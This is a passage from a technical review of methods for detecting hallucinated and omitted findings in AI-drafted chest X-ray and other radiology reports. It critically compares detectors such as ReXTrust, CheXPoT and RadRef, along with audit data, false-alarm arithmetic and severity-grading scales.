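| ReXTrust | 0.819 | 0.798–0.839 |
| Token statistics (length, probability, entropy) | 0.701 | 0.674–0.727 |

The intervals for ReXTrust and the verifiers overlap, and the verifiers' developers ran the test. Even so, the verifiers matched ReXTrust using text alone. Removing the reason for the examination from the input lowered the larger verifier's AUROC only to 0.825, so most of its information came from elsewhere, probably the draft.

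The labels help explain this result. RadNLI, a model that judges entailment between radiology sentences, marked a sentence as correct only if some sentence in the reference report supported it. A true statement that the radiologist didn't write therefore counted as a hallucination, so a verifier can score well by learning what radiologists usually write. In one example, the smaller verifier gave "No pneumothorax" an 88% probability of being correct, but only 6% to a sentence ruling out a compression deformity of the spine. Both are negative statements, but radiologists mention pneumothorax far more often.

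GPT-4o's more lenient labels for MedVersa reduce this problem, so ReXTrust's original score may not have come entirely from wording. But the result does show that a high AUROC against reference reports isn't evidence that a detector has found a conflict with the image. A direct test would compare ReXTrust with a text verifier on findings that radiologists had checked against the images.

Detectors may also use position in the text as a shortcut. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, studied captions of ordinary photographs, in which invented objects tend to appear late. Across six models, an object's position in the caption predicted whether it was invented with an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.813 for the best of five detectors that use internal signals. When they deleted the sentences before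 an object, four of these detectors gave the object a lower hallucination score. For the two that use attention weights, position accounted for over 90% of the change.

Chen and colleagues excluded trained detectors such as ReXTrust. But hidden states encode position, so a trained detector could also learn to use position as a shortcut. In a radiology report, position may also reveal the topic, since many reports describe the organs in a similar order.

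### Other drafting models

Thomas and colleagues also applied the detectors trained on MAIRA-2 to reports by CheXagent-8B without retraining them. ReXTrust's AUROC fell to 0.411, worse than chance, and at its threshold it flagged no sentences. The larger text verifier still reached 0.754. ReXTrust's failure is unsurprising because each model learns its own internal representation, so the hundredth number in a MAIRA-2 vector has no fixed relation to the hundredth number in a CheXagent vector. A hospital would have to retrain ReXTrust whenever it changed the drafting model, and probably after a substantial update too.

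Retraining ReXTrust can work. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version for each of five models that answered questions about images of the gut, using at most 2,400 labelled answers per version. The table gives AUROC values on 4,392 test questions, and "best other method" is the highest of eight untrained detectors, including RadFlag.

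| Model | RadFlag | Best other method | ReXTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Sampling would miss some of these errors. For an image of the cecum, the first part of the large bowel, Lingshu answered "colon" in eight of ten samples. For 20.4% of Lingshu's wrong answers, at least 80% of the samples agreed. Even if ReXTrust had ranked every other error above every correct answer, it would have needed an AUROC of at least 0.58 on these repeated errors to reach its overall AUROC of 0.914. It must therefore detect some of them, though perhaps not many.

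Every image in the benchmark comes with the same 12 questions, and some are probably much harder than others. A detector could also improve its score by learning from the hidden states which question the model is answering and assigning a high risk to the hard ones. Lawal and colleagues don't report a baseline that uses only the question. The answers are also short, averaging about three words for Lingshu, so the results may not carry over to full reports.

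ReXTrust's value as an abstention score for report drafts is doubtful. Thomas and colleagues discarded the 20% of MAIRA-2 reports with the worst average scores and calculated CheXbert F1 on the rest. F1 rose from 0.329 to 0.358 when they used the text verifier's scores, but fell slightly to 0.325 when they used ReXTrust's.

### Other hospitals

Both tests of ReXTrust on chest X-ray reports used MIMIC-CXR, which comes from one hospital. No published study appears to have tested ReXTrust on another hospital's reports.

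Results from text-only medical models suggest the loss could be large. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained hallucination detectors on one set of medical questions and tested them on others, keeping the language model the same. For BioMistral-7B, a detector trained on artificial questions from PubMedQA, a dataset based on research abstracts, scored 0.954 on questions of the same kind. It scored 0.499 and 0.474 on two sets of medical exam questions, close to chance. Research abstracts and exam questions differ more than data from different hospitals, but the results show that a high score on familiar data can be weak evidence of how a detector will perform elsewhere.

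### Token probabilities without training

A hospital without labelled findings could use a method that needs no training. Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, compute the token probabilities of an answer twice, once with the image and once without it. Their score, CEBaG, is

σ × (1 + |G| / L)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the tokens' log probabilities with the image, G is the change in the whole answer's log probability when the model receives the image, and L is the number of tokens. If σ is 0.8 and |G|/L is 0.5, the score is 1.2. With the same σ, the score is 0.8 if the image doesn't change the answer's log probability.

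Across four medical models and three sets of questions about images, CEBaG had an average AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.578 for RadFlag. σ alone reached 0.670, so the other factor added little. That factor raises the risk score when the image strongly affects the answer. An answer the model would have given without the image therefore gets a lower score, even though ignoring the image produces mirages. The tests covered only short answers, and CEBaG gives each answer a single score, whereas a report would need one for each finding.

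## Checking each stated finding against the image with a second model

ReXTrust and CEBaG rely on signals from the drafting model. Another approach checks the draft against a second model's analysis of the X-ray. Software splits the draft into individual claims, and the second model extracts evidence from the image, such as a probability for each disease or a box marking where a finding appears. A rule or a language model compares this evidence with each claim. If the evidence conflicts with a claim, the system flags the claim, deletes it or rewrites the sentence.

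Suppose the drafting model invents a consolidation for the ventilated patient in every draft. Repeated sampling can't catch this error, but a separately trained classifier might give consolidation a probability of only 3%. However, the classifier will sometimes contradict a true finding or confirm a false one. The two models may also share some mistakes, since many such models are trained on the same few public datasets.

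### Training on altered sentences

Mahmood, Machado Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports*, trained an early checker of this kind, called an examiner. They altered each of 2,557 radiologist-written reports from Indiana University in three ways: by adding a finding, swapping one finding for another, and reversing a finding ("There is pneumothorax" becomes "There is no pneumothorax"). CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, converted each image and each sentence into 512 numbers. A linear classifier then learned to tell real sentences from altered ones using the 1,024 numbers for each image and sentence pair.

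The examiner was 84.2% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.87. About 72% of the test sentences were real, so accepting every sentence would have given about 72% accuracy. The published averages imply that the examiner caught about 60% of the altered sentences and wrongly rejected about 7% of the real ones.

It is doubtful that the examiner checks sentences against the image at all. A linear classifier computes

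score = w₁ · (image vector) + w₂ · (sentence vector) + b

For a given patient, the image adds the same amount to every sentence's score, so if "There is no pneumothorax" scores higher than "There is pneumothorax" for one patient, it does for every patient. The examiner probably learned which sentences are unusual in a report, as Thomas and colleagues' text verifiers may have. Neural networks can learn whether a sentence matches an image, but those Mahmood and colleagues tried performed about as well as the linear classifier.

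The researchers also deleted the rejected sentences from 198 AI reports and measured how similar each report was to the radiologist's. Deletion made 60 reports more similar and 83 less similar, and left 55 the same. The paper reports a 16.1% improvement because its formula, (60 + 55 − 83) / 198, counts unchanged reports as successes. Without them in the numerator, the result is −11.6%.

### Checking where a finding is

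In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) redesigned the checker to assess individual findings and their locations. Their software reduces each sentence to a standard label, such as "pulmonary edema, present, right lung", so differences in wording matter less. The training set has over 27 million altered examples, in which a finding is reversed, put in the wrong place or replaced by another. The new network can learn how an image and a finding fit together. It predicts whether the finding is real and draws a box around it, which the software compares with the location in the draft. This could reveal that the draft puts the ventilated patient's effusion on the wrong side.

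The network was 90–94% accurate on four datasets, compared with 78–84% for the 2023 examiner. But most of the examples are fake, so rejecting everything would also give high accuracy. On MS-CXR, that would be about 92% accurate if the test portion has the same mix as the whole dataset, and the network reached 94%. The result on VinDr-CXR is more convincing, because the network reached 90% and rejecting everything would be about 73% accurate. The boxes were only roughly right, with an average intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, of 0.49–0.57.

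The paper also reports a concordance of 0.997 between the checker's error scores and scores based on the true findings. This concordance is between averages for seven drafting models on four datasets. False alarms and missed errors can cancel out in an average, so the checker may rank drafting models well but still be unreliable on individual findings.

A model that locates findings may also draw a box for something that isn't there. Song, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, try to detect this by asking for a second box. GPT-4.1-mini extracts each structure or lesion from the text, and a small vision-language model locates it in the image. The small model must then locate a counterfactual, a related term that should be somewhere else, such as "right kidney" if the text says "left kidney". The uncertainty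 score is

U = 1 − (s⁺ − IoU × s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the model's confidence in the first box, s⁻ is its confidence in the second, and IoU measures their overlap. In one example, the model located a brain tumour with a confidence of 0.839 and found nothing for "a normal brain", so U was 0.161. In another, the text wrongly described a normal right kidney, and the model drew a box with a confidence of 0.536. That box alone would give a U of 0.464, below the threshold of about 0.6 that Song and colleagues consider a good balance. But the model also drew an overlapping box for "thoracic cavity" with a confidence of 0.954, which raised U to 0.815, high enough to flag the finding.

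The method worked much better on MRI than on CT:

| Scan | Hallucinations caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 92–97% | 90–94% |
| CT | 60–63% | 60–68% |

The ranges cover text from four models, and about half of all the examples were hallucinated. On CT, prompting GPT-5.1 to check the text caught more hallucinations in text from three of the four models, with similar precision.

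The second box matters most when confidence is measured by how closely several sampled boxes agree. The AUROC was 0.881 with the second box and 0.357 without it, which means that without it the sampled boxes tended to agree more closely for hallucinated items than for real ones. As with a drafting model, then, agreement among a checker's samples doesn't prove that a finding is real.

The test may favour the method, because Song and colleagues created the hallucinations from mutually exclusive labels, and the counterfactuals are also mutually exclusive terms. The test included no chest X-rays. Negative findings are also difficult for any method based on boxes, since "no pneumothorax" doesn't correspond to any one area of the image.

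### Measuring a breathing tube

The position of a breathing tube is easier to check because it comes down to a distance between two points. Heiman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactCheXcker*, built a system that measures it:

1. GPT-4o mini reads the draft and writes a query, such as "measure the distance between the endotracheal tube and the carina".
2. A language model writes a short program to answer it.
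3. The program calls specialised image models. One decides whether a tube is present, and another locates its tip and the carina. The software converts the distance from pixels to centimetres.
4. The system corrects the measurement, or removes the phrase if it finds no tube.

The researchers had to add a fixed rule that classifies a distance of 3–7 cm as correct placement, because GPT-4o mini couldn't reliably tell whether a number was above or below a limit.

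Across reports from 11 drafting models, the average error fell from 1.93 to 0.82 cm. This is a 58% reduction, which Heiman and colleagues call a 135% improvement because they divide the reduction by the new error instead of the original. The share of tube mentions that were correct rose from 49% to 65%. Better drafts gained less. RaDialog's error fell only from 0.99 to 0.86 cm, and correction raised RadFM's error from 0.65 to 1.04 cm.

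These results reflect the limits of the image models. The model that locates the tube tip and the carina is off by 0.94 cm on average. The model that detects tubes finds 99% of them, but only 57% of its positive results are correct. A team of radiologists reviewed 20 failures and attributed 12 to a misidentified tube, seven to a carina obscured by haze and one to a rotated image.

The tip of the ventilated patient's tube is in the right main bronchus, below the carina, but the draft puts it 4 cm above. The distance function, as published, returns how far the tip is from the carina but not whether it is above or below. If the tip were 2 cm below the carina, the system would correctly flag the tube for repositioning, but the rewritten sentence might still place the tip above the carina. The system also edits only drafts that mention a tube. When the researchers ran it on every image, it missed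 fewer tubes but reported many more that weren't there.

### A drafting model that looks again

In *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model that drafts the report also checks it. It is trained in three stages. First, it learns to link hedged phrases in radiologists' reports, such as "may" or "cannot exclude", to areas of the image. Next, it is trained on about 2,000 examples of written reasoning in which an uncertain sentence triggers a second look at the image. The model then outputs a box and pointers to the image patches inside it before continuing its reasoning. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it partly for choosing areas that match the accompanying text better than random areas of the same size.

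By the researchers' standard, 35.0% of the 3,858 MIMIC-CXR test images needed a second look. The final model took a second look at 51.6% of the images, including 64.3% of those that needed one. About 44% of its second looks were therefore at images that needed one, compared with 35% if images were chosen at random. Before reinforcement learning, the model did no better than chance.

The final model outperformed the earlier models in the comparison on most measures of report quality. But when Chen and colleagues removed the reward for matching areas to text, average CheXbert precision rose from 18.0% to 26.1%, while recall fell slightly. The reward may therefore have increased the number of invented findings. A second check by the same model also can't provide independent evidence.

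### When the evidence doesn't mention the finding

A second model can avoid being influenced by the draft report if it never sees the report. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from the X-ray alone. A separate checker then received the checklist and one sentence from a report, but not the image.

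One test of the system used 273 pairs of X-rays. The labels for each pair agreed on 11 findings and differed on the one that the sentence described, so the sentence was correct for one image and wrong for the other. A system that ignored the image could not tell the two cases apart from the wording. With a simple rule as the checker, the system rejected 54% of the wrong sentences but also 38% of the correct ones. Without the checklist training, it barely separated the two. The labels came from the original reports, so some may be wrong, but the result still suggests that checking against the image is much harder than one would expect from the scores on altered sentences.

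The checklists often left findings out, and the checkers handled these gaps very differently. Eight language models accepted between 1% and 97% of correct negative statements about findings the checklist didn't mention, such as "no pleural effusion". Marking every unmentioned finding as absent raised acceptance to at least 97% for all but one model. But the models then also accepted most incorrect negative statements, including the ventilated patient's "no pneumothorax".

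### CheXPoT: deleting what the classifier doesn't support

Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026), in *CheXPoT*, avoid such gaps by giving every image a value for each of the 14 CheXbert labels. Their system rewrites the draft automatically:

1. RadGraph extracts entities from the draft, and GPT-4o mini turns them into claims that a program can test, such as "pleural effusion exists".
2. A DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, estimates a probability for each label. A threshold converts it to present or absent. A technique called Grad-CAM adds the point in the image that most influenced the classifier.
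3. GPT-4.1 writes code to test the claims against this table. It sees the table's structure but not its contents, so the values can't influence the code.
4. The software runs the code and discards inconclusive answers. GPT-4o mini then corrects the draft using the remaining ones.

The process takes about nine seconds per report and costs less than one cent.

The published example shows how much detail the table leaves out. The draft describes a right-sided chest tube and a prominent pleural effusion. The code can check whether there is an effusion, but not whether it is prominent, and it can't check anything about the chest tube, including its side and position. The Grad-CAM points don't help much, since eight of the 14 labels share the same point near a corner of the image. In the ventilated patient's draft, CheXPoT could catch the invented consolidation and the false "no pneumothorax",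 but it would miss the same four errors as a comparison of CheXbert labels.

Guo and colleagues tested CheXPoT on MedGemma's drafts for 4,145 images from CheXpert Plus. Their main result is that precision rose from 19.2% to 46.8% and recall from 28.5% to 52.4%. These are micro-averages, which pool the positive labels from all 14 classes. "No Finding" accounts for 3,210 of the 5,852 positive labels in the reference reports, so it dominates the result. The published table makes it possible to recalculate the averages without it:

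| Labels included | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 19.2% | 46.8% | 28.5% | 52.4% |
| Without "No Finding" | about 15% | about 22% | about 46% | about 34% |
| Without "No Finding" or "Support Devices" | about 12% | about 25% | about 33% | about 21% |
| Pleural effusion only | 17.6% | 37.6% | 44.1% | 22.3% |
| Pneumothorax only | 8.5% | 34.9% | 31.7% | 14.9% |

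CheXPoT therefore makes the remaining positive findings more reliable, but it also removes many true ones. The overall rise in recall comes entirely from "No Finding". CheXbert applies that label when a report states no disease, so a draft can receive it if every abnormality is deleted. MedGemma's drafts correctly received the label for about 470 patients, and the rewritten reports for about 2,160. This benefits the additional patients, whose drafts had listed diseases that their radiologists didn't report. But giving every patient the same normal report would score higher on the micro-average, with 77% precision, 55% recall and an F1 of 64%, compared with an F1 of 49% for CheXPoT.

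Across the 13 other labels, CheXPoT removed about 3,800 false positives and about 300 true positives, which raised F1 from about 22% to 27%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the finding. MedGemma's drafts correctly reported about 32 of the 101 pneumothoraces in the test set. Correction reduced that number to about 15, while reducing false reports of pneumothorax from about 340 to 28. Most of those false reports would probably have led to a second look at the image, whereas a missed pneumothorax can be life-threatening for a patient on a ventilator.

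The abstract's statement that there were no significant decreases applies only to precision and F1. On LLaVA-Med's drafts, recall fell significantly for pneumothorax, effusion, atelectasis and pneumonia. MAIRA-2's drafts show a similar pattern to MedGemma's. With "No Finding" excluded, their precision rose from about 13% to 21%, while recall fell from 56% to 38%.

CheXPoT's classifier was also trained on CheXbert labels like those used in the evaluation, so part of the gain may come from predicting what radiologists tend to mention, as with the text verifiers. No radiologist reviewed the rewritten reports.

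### Flagging instead of deleting

Automatic deletion can replace invented findings with omissions of real ones. When CheXPoT removes a true pneumothorax, the radiologist receives a report with no sign that the draft mentioned one. The published results don't show whether the rewritten reports omit the pneumothorax or, worse, state that there is none.

Flagging a sentence would leave it in the report and show the radiologist that it conflicts with the classifier's output. If CheXPoT had flagged the pneumothorax claims it removed, it would have produced about 330 flags across the 4,145 reports, or one for every 12 or 13 reports. About 95% of the flags would have been correct. The other 17 or so would have marked true pneumothoraces, which a radiologist could have confirmed by looking at the image.

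RAD-LINTER, the checker in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, uses an image classifier to score nine findings from 0 to 1 and a small language model to compare the scores with the report. It flags a finding if the score is at least 0.6 and the report doesn't affirm it, or if the score is 0.2 or less and the report does. The flag names the finding, so the radiologist can look up its score.

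To test the comparison step alone, the researchers paired each of two reports with each of two sets of scores from other patients. Two of the four combinations matched and two conflicted, so a checker that used only the report or only the scores would be right half the time. RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of 524 combinations correctly, compared with 80.5% for a keyword-based checker and 52.7% for RAD-LINTER's language model without special training.

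A small trained model can therefore reliably compare a report with classifier scores, at least for the findings in this test. About three-quarters of the groups of four concerned an enlarged heart or atelectasis, and none concerned pneumothorax. The test also treated the classifier's scores as correct, so a flag counted as right even if the classifier had misread the image. Getting image evidence accurate enough to justify the flags is harder than comparing the report with the scores.

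## Finding what the draft leaves out

The ventilated patient's draft doesn't mention the 12 mm nodule in the right upper lung. RadFlag, the RadGraph-based score and ReXTrust estimate how likely a sentence or finding in the draft is to be wrong, so they have nothing to score for the nodule. Zhang and colleagues leave omissions to complementary methods, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sentence score overlooks completeness. Their score for whole reports responds to omissions, but it can't identify the missing finding.

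Language models that review text also often miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a 2026 study of AI-written clinical notes, the best configurations caught between 24.6% and 36.9% of omissions. Physicians did about as well in an earlier study with planted errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside the note found about half.

### Silence and false negation

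The same draft also includes "no pneumothorax", although the image shows one. A detector can score this false negation because it is a statement. The RadGraph-based score is more sensitive to it than RadFlag is.

Radiologists often leave out normal findings, so a doctor may read a report that doesn't mention pneumothorax the same way as one that says "no pneumothorax". A detector has to treat the two differently, because to catch an omission it first needs a list of findings the draft could have mentioned. That list can come from other drafts written for the same image, an image classifier or a fixed checklist.

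### Reversing the comparison

A detector could run RadFlag's comparison in reverse and look for findings that several samples state and the draft doesn't. It could reuse the ten samples that RadFlag has already generated. For the ventilated patient, the result might be:

| Finding stated in samples but not in the draft | Samples | On the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Right pleural effusion | 6 of 10 | yes |
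| Pulmonary oedema | 4 of 10 | no |
| Nodule, right upper lung | 3 of 10 | yes |
| Left pneumothorax | 2 of 10 | yes |
| Rib fracture | 1 of 10 | no |

A threshold of three samples would flag the omitted nodule and the effusion that the draft put on the wrong side, but it would also raise one false alarm and miss the pneumothorax. A threshold of two would catch all three errors.

The threshold has to be low because a model that omits a finding from its draft will probably omit it from most samples too. If the nodule appears in 10% of the model's reports, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten samples will include it, but only a 7% chance that three or more will. A low threshold also lets in more invented findings. Wang and Li found the same trade-off. Combining the outputs of six models cut fabricated findings by up to 84.8% but increased omissions.

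No published study appears to have tested reverse sampling with a drafting model's own samples. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a metric designed to score a report without a reference. For each of 69 chest findings, MedGemma-27B answers whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. The metric averages the first "yes" probability with one minus the second to get a belief between 0 and 1 that the finding is present, so a model that answers "yes" to everything ends up near 0.5. A second model, RadVLM-7B, describes the image five times without being asked about any particular finding. If the share of descriptions that mention a finding is higher than the belief, that share replaces the belief.

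RadRef then compares each belief b with the draft. Before weighting, a finding earns

- b − 0.75 if the draft states it
- 0.25 − b if the draft denies it
- 0 if the draft doesn't mention it

When the belief in a finding is 0.80, a report scores 0.05 for stating it, −0.55 for denying it, and 0 for not mentioning it. The metric therefore penalises a false denial far more than an omission. In the published example, a draft by MAIRA-2 omits a pleural effusion with a belief of 0.80. The radiologist's report scores 0.20 and the draft scores 0.04, but the missing effusion accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.16 difference.

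RadRef matched the radiologists' judgment of which of two reports had fewer omissions in 70.2% of ReXVal pairs, excluding ties. GREEN, which needs a reference report, matched it in 68.5%. However, RadRef's agreement with the radiologists fell to 55.7% when the researchers replaced the list of findings with one based on another medical vocabulary.

In a second test, two radiologists marked the omissions in 100 AI drafts and the 100 original reports on the same images. RadRef's rankings of the two reports on each image had a Kendall's tau of 0.295 with the radiologists' rankings, compared with 0.386 between the two radiologists. Among the AI drafts alone, RadRef agreed with one radiologist on 64.1% of pairs but with the other on 53.0%, which is not distinguishable from chance at this sample size. Because these tests measure how well RadRef ranks whole reports, they don't show how often a finding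 it flags as missing is really on the image. A radiologist would need to know that before acting on a flag.

### The base-rate problem

The second mechanism runs an independent classifier on the image and lists any positive findings missing from the draft. RAD-LINTER has such a rule, but most flags for a rare finding may be false alarms.

Suppose a finding is present in 1% of studies and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of 10,000 studies, 100 have the finding, and the classifier detects 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 studies without the finding, which is 11 false alarms for each correct detection.

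The ratio is worse for omissions, because the draft already mentions some of the 90 true findings. If drafts miss a share m of the real cases, the number of false alarms per omission found is

(1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) / (prevalence × m × sensitivity)

This assumes that the classifier is as sensitive to omitted findings as to reported ones, and that the draft doesn't invent the finding in the same studies as the classifier. With a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives:

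| Real cases that drafts miss | Specificity 90% | Specificity 98% | Specificity 99.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 37 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 220 | 44 | 4.4 |

The first row is close to the 71% of pneumothoraces that general-purpose models missed in HalluCXR. A better drafting model makes each flag less likely to be right. The real ratios are probably higher, since a faint pneumothorax that the drafting model misses is also harder for the classifier to detect.

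False alarms also accumulate across findings. If a classifier checks 12 findings with 90% specificity for each, and its errors are independent, 72% of healthy patients get at least one false alarm. With 69 findings, as in RadRef's list, even 99% specificity would give half of them at least one false alarm.

### Audits of signed reports

The best measurements of this kind of check come from reports that radiologists had already signed. Software analyses each scan for a finding, a text parser or a person determines whether the report mentions it, and specialists review the disagreements.

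Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues (2019) ran haemorrhage software on head CTs whose reports described no bleeding, using scans from six US imaging sites (*Utility of Artificial Intelligence Tool as a Prospective Radiology Peer Reviewer*). Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022) did the same at a trauma centre in Melbourne (*Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*). *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* covers emergency scans from a main hospital and 17 others that send their scans out for reading. Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023) checked six findings at a British hospital trust (*A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*).

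| Finding and audit | Examinations | Cases reviewed | Omissions confirmed | Reviewed per omission | Examinations per omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage, US sites | 5,585 | 28 | 16 | 1.8 | 349 |
| Brain haemorrhage, Melbourne | 2,916 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 729 |
| Brain haemorrhage, emergency CT | 4,946 | 162 | 29 | 5.6 | 171 |
| Emphysema on CT, UK | 3,142 | 63 | 29 | 2.2 | 108 |
| Aortic dilatation on CT, UK | 3,142 | 37 | 16 | 2.3 | 196 |
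| Pulmonary embolism on CT, UK | 2,131 | 52 | 6 | 8.7 | 355 |
| Lung nodules on CT, UK | 3,142 | 109 | 10 | 11 | 314 |
| Rib fractures on X-ray, UK | 9,864 | 36 | 2 | 18 | 4,932 |
| Pneumothorax on X-ray, UK | 9,657 | 33 | 0 | – | – |

The 162 cases in the third row include scans where the report described a bleed but the software found none. In 33 of those cases the report was right, so the software missed slightly more bleeds than the radiologists did.

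The haemorrhage audits needed few reviews because the software raised few false alarms. In the US audit, it wrongly flagged 12 of about 5,570 scans, or 0.2%. That rate may not hold in routine use. The Melbourne audit produced ten clear false alarms, but in a later live test at the same hospital, the software wrongly flagged about 3% of scans without a bleed. If 90% of the audited scans were free of bleeding, a 3% rate would have produced about 80 false alarms. Zia and colleagues don't explain the difference. The live test and the audit also illustrate the base-rate problem, since 82% of the flags in the live test marked a real bleed, but only four of the 20 flags in the audit (20%) marked one that nobody had reported.

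In the British audit, weak text parsing caused many of the false alarms. For 65 of the 109 nodule flags, the report described the nodule in words the parser didn't recognise, such as "lesion" or "metastases". Without those flags, reviewers would have looked at 4.4 cases per missed nodule instead of 11. A check on AI drafts would have the same problem, although a newer language model would probably recognise more of the wording.

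Bhatia and colleagues' audit counted only the misses that the software detected, so it can't support their conclusion that their radiologists missed far fewer findings than the usual estimate of 3–5%. The vendor had set the software to a sensitivity of 50% for nodules, rib fractures and emphysema, so the true number of misses could be at least twice as high. In *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* (2022), Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues avoided this limitation by having two thoracic radiologists review all 2,407 X-rays, whether or not the software flagged them.

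A second radiologist would also catch many of these omissions. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 examinations for brain haemorrhage, each read by two radiologists. The algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first reader had missed, but the second reader found 16 of them. The software found eight bleeds that both readers had missed, or one for every 488 examinations.

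*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) reported a far lower yield. The nodule software disagreed with the report on 546 of 650 chest CTs, and a thoracic radiologist agreed with the report in all but two of those. The radiologists had seen the software's output before they wrote the reports, so they could have already included any nodules it helped them find. The 546 also include disagreements about size, number and location. Only 180 were about the detection of a nodule that the researchers classed as important enough to affect follow-up. The result is a poor estimate of how often radiologists miss nodules, but it shows that comparing every detail can produce a disagreement on most scans.

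All these audits examined reports written by radiologists. AI drafts probably omit more findings, so the same software should find more omissions per 1,000 drafts, and a larger share of its flags should be correct. No published study appears to have measured either figure for AI drafts.

### A checklist for every draft

A hospital could instead require every draft to address a fixed list of critical findings. For chest X-rays, *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm* suggests which ones to include. Among 279 reports that radiologists later corrected with an addendum, the most common missed findings were pneumothorax (100 reports), consolidation (62), lung nodules (54), rib fractures (48) and pleural effusion (15). Corrected reports are a biased sample, because someone had to notice each error. These five findings also don't include tubes and catheters, which any checklist for a ventilated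 patient should cover.

With a checklist, the model has to report each listed finding, such as a nodule, as present or absent, and a detector can score either answer. The answer may still be wrong, as in Kale and Bajwa's study, where two open models reported every pneumothorax as absent.

Vosoughi and colleagues penalised some versions of their checklist model for leaving a finding out. These versions stated every finding, but the researchers detected no improvement in how well they distinguished correct from incorrect sentences. In a test on 149 X-rays for which a report sentence correctly ruled out a finding, one penalised model marked that finding as present on 46.3%, compared with 28.2% for a matched model without the penalty. Forcing the model to answer had reduced omissions but increased false positives. A checklist is therefore only useful with a separate check of each answer, and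 it can't help with findings that aren't on it.

### What counts as an omission

Radiologists deliberately leave out minor findings, so a detector that flags every unmentioned abnormality would also flag many reasonable reports. In the Melbourne audit, three of the nine confirmed bleeds were expected after surgery, so the software correctly detected blood in those cases but did not find an error in the report.

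RadMatch judges omissions by their consequences. Corbière and colleagues excuse a missing normal statement if it is routine, and a missing routine abnormality doesn't affect their main score. A 7 mm gallbladder polyp ranks above routine because it needs follow-up, while findings below the size limit for follow-up are routine. The rubric in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) similarly separates whole reports whose omissions would lead to the wrong treatment from those that are merely less complete. It also allows for an AI draft that is more complete than the radiologist's report.

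Even with such rules, experts can disagree about the same case. In an example from *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed a report that described a moderate left pneumothorax. Two of them changed nothing. The third noticed a slight flattening of the heart's left border, which can indicate that trapped air is pressing on the heart, and marked its omission from the report as critical.

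Reference reports are a poor standard for testing an omission detector, because a correct flag for a nodule that the radiologist also left out is counted as a false alarm. A fair test requires radiologists to recheck the image for each flag, as they did in the audits, and to recheck a sample of unflagged images to estimate how many omissions the detector misses.

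## Whether flags catch the errors clinicians consider serious

Recall and AUROC count every error equally, although some errors are far more dangerous than others. In a study by Corbière and colleagues, radiologists rated 71% of the errors in altered CT reports insignificant. Suppose a detector ranks all of these insignificant errors above every correct statement, but ranks the other 29% no better than chance. Its AUROC would be 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 ≈ 0.86, close to ReXTrust's 0.875, even though it can't distinguish the more serious errors from correct statements. Researchers therefore have to grade the severity of each error to find out whether flags catch the serious ones.

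### Grading severity

| Scale | What it grades | Grades | Who assigns them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust's tiers | Each finding in the draft, right or wrong | Emergency; needs action but not urgently; insignificant; other | GPT-4o |
| RADPEER | The whole report | 1, 2a, 2b, 3a, 3b | Radiologists |
| CRIMSON | Each abnormal finding | 1 (urgent), 0.5 (actionable), 0.25 (not actionable), 0 (expected or benign) | GPT-5.2 |

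RADPEER, the scale that Lim and colleagues used, has a number for the degree of disagreement and a letter b for a clinically significant miss. Missing a barely visible pneumothorax might be scored 2b and missing an obvious one 3b, though either miss could put the patient in the same danger. RADPEER also grades the report as a whole, so it can't show whether a detector flagged the sentence that caused the bad grade.

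Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, designed a report metric that weights each finding by its consequences. They developed the rules with cardiothoracic radiologists, and the weights depend on the patient's age and the reason for the examination. Calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have 0.5 in a 25-year-old. If the draft mentions a real finding but gets an important detail wrong, it earns partial credit:

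credit = w × w / (w + E)

Here w is the finding's weight, and E is 0.5 times the number of significant errors of detail. The score is the total credit minus the weight of any invented findings, all divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference report. A normal report written without looking at the image scores 0 if the patient has any abnormality with a weight above 0.

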